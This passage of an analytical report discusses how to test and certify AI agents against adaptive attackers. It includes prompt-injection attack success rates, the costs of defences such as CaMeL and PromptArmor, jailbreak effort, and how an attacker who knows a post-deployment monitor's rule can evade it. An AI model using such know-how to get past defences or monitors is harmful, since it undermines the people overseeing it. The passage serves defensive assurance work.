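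| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had no failures in 100 scenarios against the weaker attacker, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate against that attacker is below about 3%. Against the stronger attacker, its failure rate was 13% with the same number of attempts and 34% with the full number.

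The attacker also benefited from experience. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the stronger attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker began with no stored strategies, but in 5% when the attacker could also save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario may therefore make a system look safer than it is against a persistent opponent.

### What can still be claimed about an AI agent

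In all these tests, the testers assume that the system in use will be the one they examined. Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind the 240 testing practices they reviewed, and argue that AI agents weaken all eight. Four of these assumptions already caused problems in the port example: that testers can sort behaviour into kinds, that they know the inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent, and that old results stay valid until somebody changes the system.

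The other four assumptions testers make are that an agent will connect only to tools and systems they know about, that its goal will stay fixed, that components will behave together much as they did apart, and that a human supervisor will understand the agent well enough, and have enough time, to stop it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the assumption about components failed. Two models each gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but a malicious user who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. Adding the two separate rates gives less than 6%.

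Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for use in a headquarters. They think testers could support narrower claims as testing methods improve.

- The agent is fit for a particular role under stated conditions, such as summarising public reports at the port.
- Reviewers can recognise a bad step even when the final answer looks right. At the port, that would mean noticing that the agent had set aside six reports.
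- Ordinary software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they happen.
- The agent's behaviour varies by no more than a measured amount when it repeats the same task from the same starting point.

Even these claims are harder to support in war than elsewhere. The makers of self-driving cars can define a set of conditions by weather, type of road and speed, but an enemy will try to create conditions outside any set an army defines. Richard and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the methods they suggest are new and untried in military command, and they leave open how to show that human supervision works.

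An opponent may also wait until testing ends before acting. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite assessment cannot rule out such an opponent.

### Precautions and their costs

A test result is more useful if it comes with a description of what the opponent knows, what they can alter and how many attempts they get. An operator can compare "no successes in 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each" with the opponents it expects, but it can't do that with "secure against prompt injection". However, every further kind of opponent needs another test, and a single full run of Google DeepMind's attacker could take 32,000 attempts. If the operator publishes the description, real opponents can also see which attacks nobody has tried.

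Limiting what a system can do makes predictions of its behavior depend less on the attacker's skill. CaMeL, a design that *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains and extends, works much like the two-agent arrangement for intelligence work, with a planner that receives only the user's request. The protection fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request, because the planner treats everything in the request as trusted.

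The drawbacks of such limits vary a good deal. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's developers, who reported that their system completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. In another test, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but scored 27.5% for usefulness. A different defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of attacks and scored 90%. An office that handles routine correspondence might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but its higher rate of successful attacks might be unacceptable to a unit that can launch missiles.

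Limits can also be poorly suited to an agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's main principle to a coding agent that can type any command. Neither adaptation measurably improved security, and the Progent adaptation reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper applies this finding only to its own adaptations.

Monitoring after deployment is a defense against an attacker who waits until testing is over. In Singh's simulated tests, an attacker who knew the monitoring rule and could see its current reading caused 3.81 violations per 24 assigned tasks, compared with 12 without monitoring. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it permanently shut the system down in 45 of 48 attacked runs, so the system completed only about 12 of its 24 tasks on average. At the unmonitored rate, 12 tasks would have led to about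 six violations, so most of the reduction came from the system doing less work.

A monitor also needs reliable information about outcomes, and it can't undo harm done before the alarm. If it keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, it may adjust to a slow change and never raise the alarm. Richard and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a fixed reference as well, such as a copy frozen at approval.

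Test results should expire. Richard and colleagues propose that each result carry a condition under which it lapses and a named person responsible for it. The condition might be a new tool, a new agent in the team or a measured change in behaviour. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which comes largely from the US Defense Department, also makes approval depend on retesting at intervals or after particular events. The arrival of a stronger attacker should be one of those events, since one made Claude Opus 5's earlier results out of date even though the model had not changed.

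Retesting takes time that armed forces may not have. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Software-Defined Defence* that defence platforms take a decade or more to procure, while their software has to change within days or hours. If a full test takes two weeks and the software changes every week, every result will apply to a version that is no longer in use. Sofia and colleagues want to demonstrate incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. Testing only the parts that had changed would save the most time, but for AI agents it would rely on the doubtful assumption that components behave the same way together as they did separately.

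Fallback behaviour is what a system does when it can't be trusted to continue. A drone may fly home, or a classifier may decline to answer and pass the case to a person. This lets the operator predict at least what will happen after a suspected attack. But an opponent can set off the fallback on purpose. If a checkpoint camera refers 50 vehicles a day to guards who can inspect 100, an opponent who sends another 200 odd-looking vehicles in a day will overwhelm the guards without fooling the camera. The people who take over also need practice, because after relying for a long time on a system that works well, they are less ready for it to fail.

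### How strong an attacker to assume

Practitioners can fairly object that the strongest possible attacker is too strict a standard. Few opponents have a research team, unlimited attempts and full knowledge of the defence. An operator who insisted on an unbreakable defence might never deploy anything, or might reject a filter that would stop most of the attacks it actually faced. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. The test in the Defense Department's framework is likewise whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since no system is free of risk.

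Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of a defence should not limit the attacker's computing power, because a good result may then reflect the limit rather than the defence. They would accept a defence that takes more computing power to break than anyone has, as good encryption does, but not one that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within a day.

That is a sound rule for researchers who claim that a defence works, but an operator also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks of an older filter. The only one they found for a newer design took 100 hours. Both filters could be broken, but the newer one appears to have been considerably harder to break.

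Whether 100 hours is enough depends on what an attacker gains. At $100 an hour, the attack costs $10,000. A criminal who makes $500 from each victim would lose money on a single victim but break even after 20 if the same method worked on all of them. A state that wanted to disable an air-defence system for one night would readily pay $10,000. The strict standard therefore suits systems where a single success would be disastrous, or where one attack would work against many users. For a spam filter that its operator retrains every week, a test against the tricks spammers currently use may be enough.

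Estimates of effort also go out of date. The 100 hours were a person's working time, and attack programs can now do much of that work.
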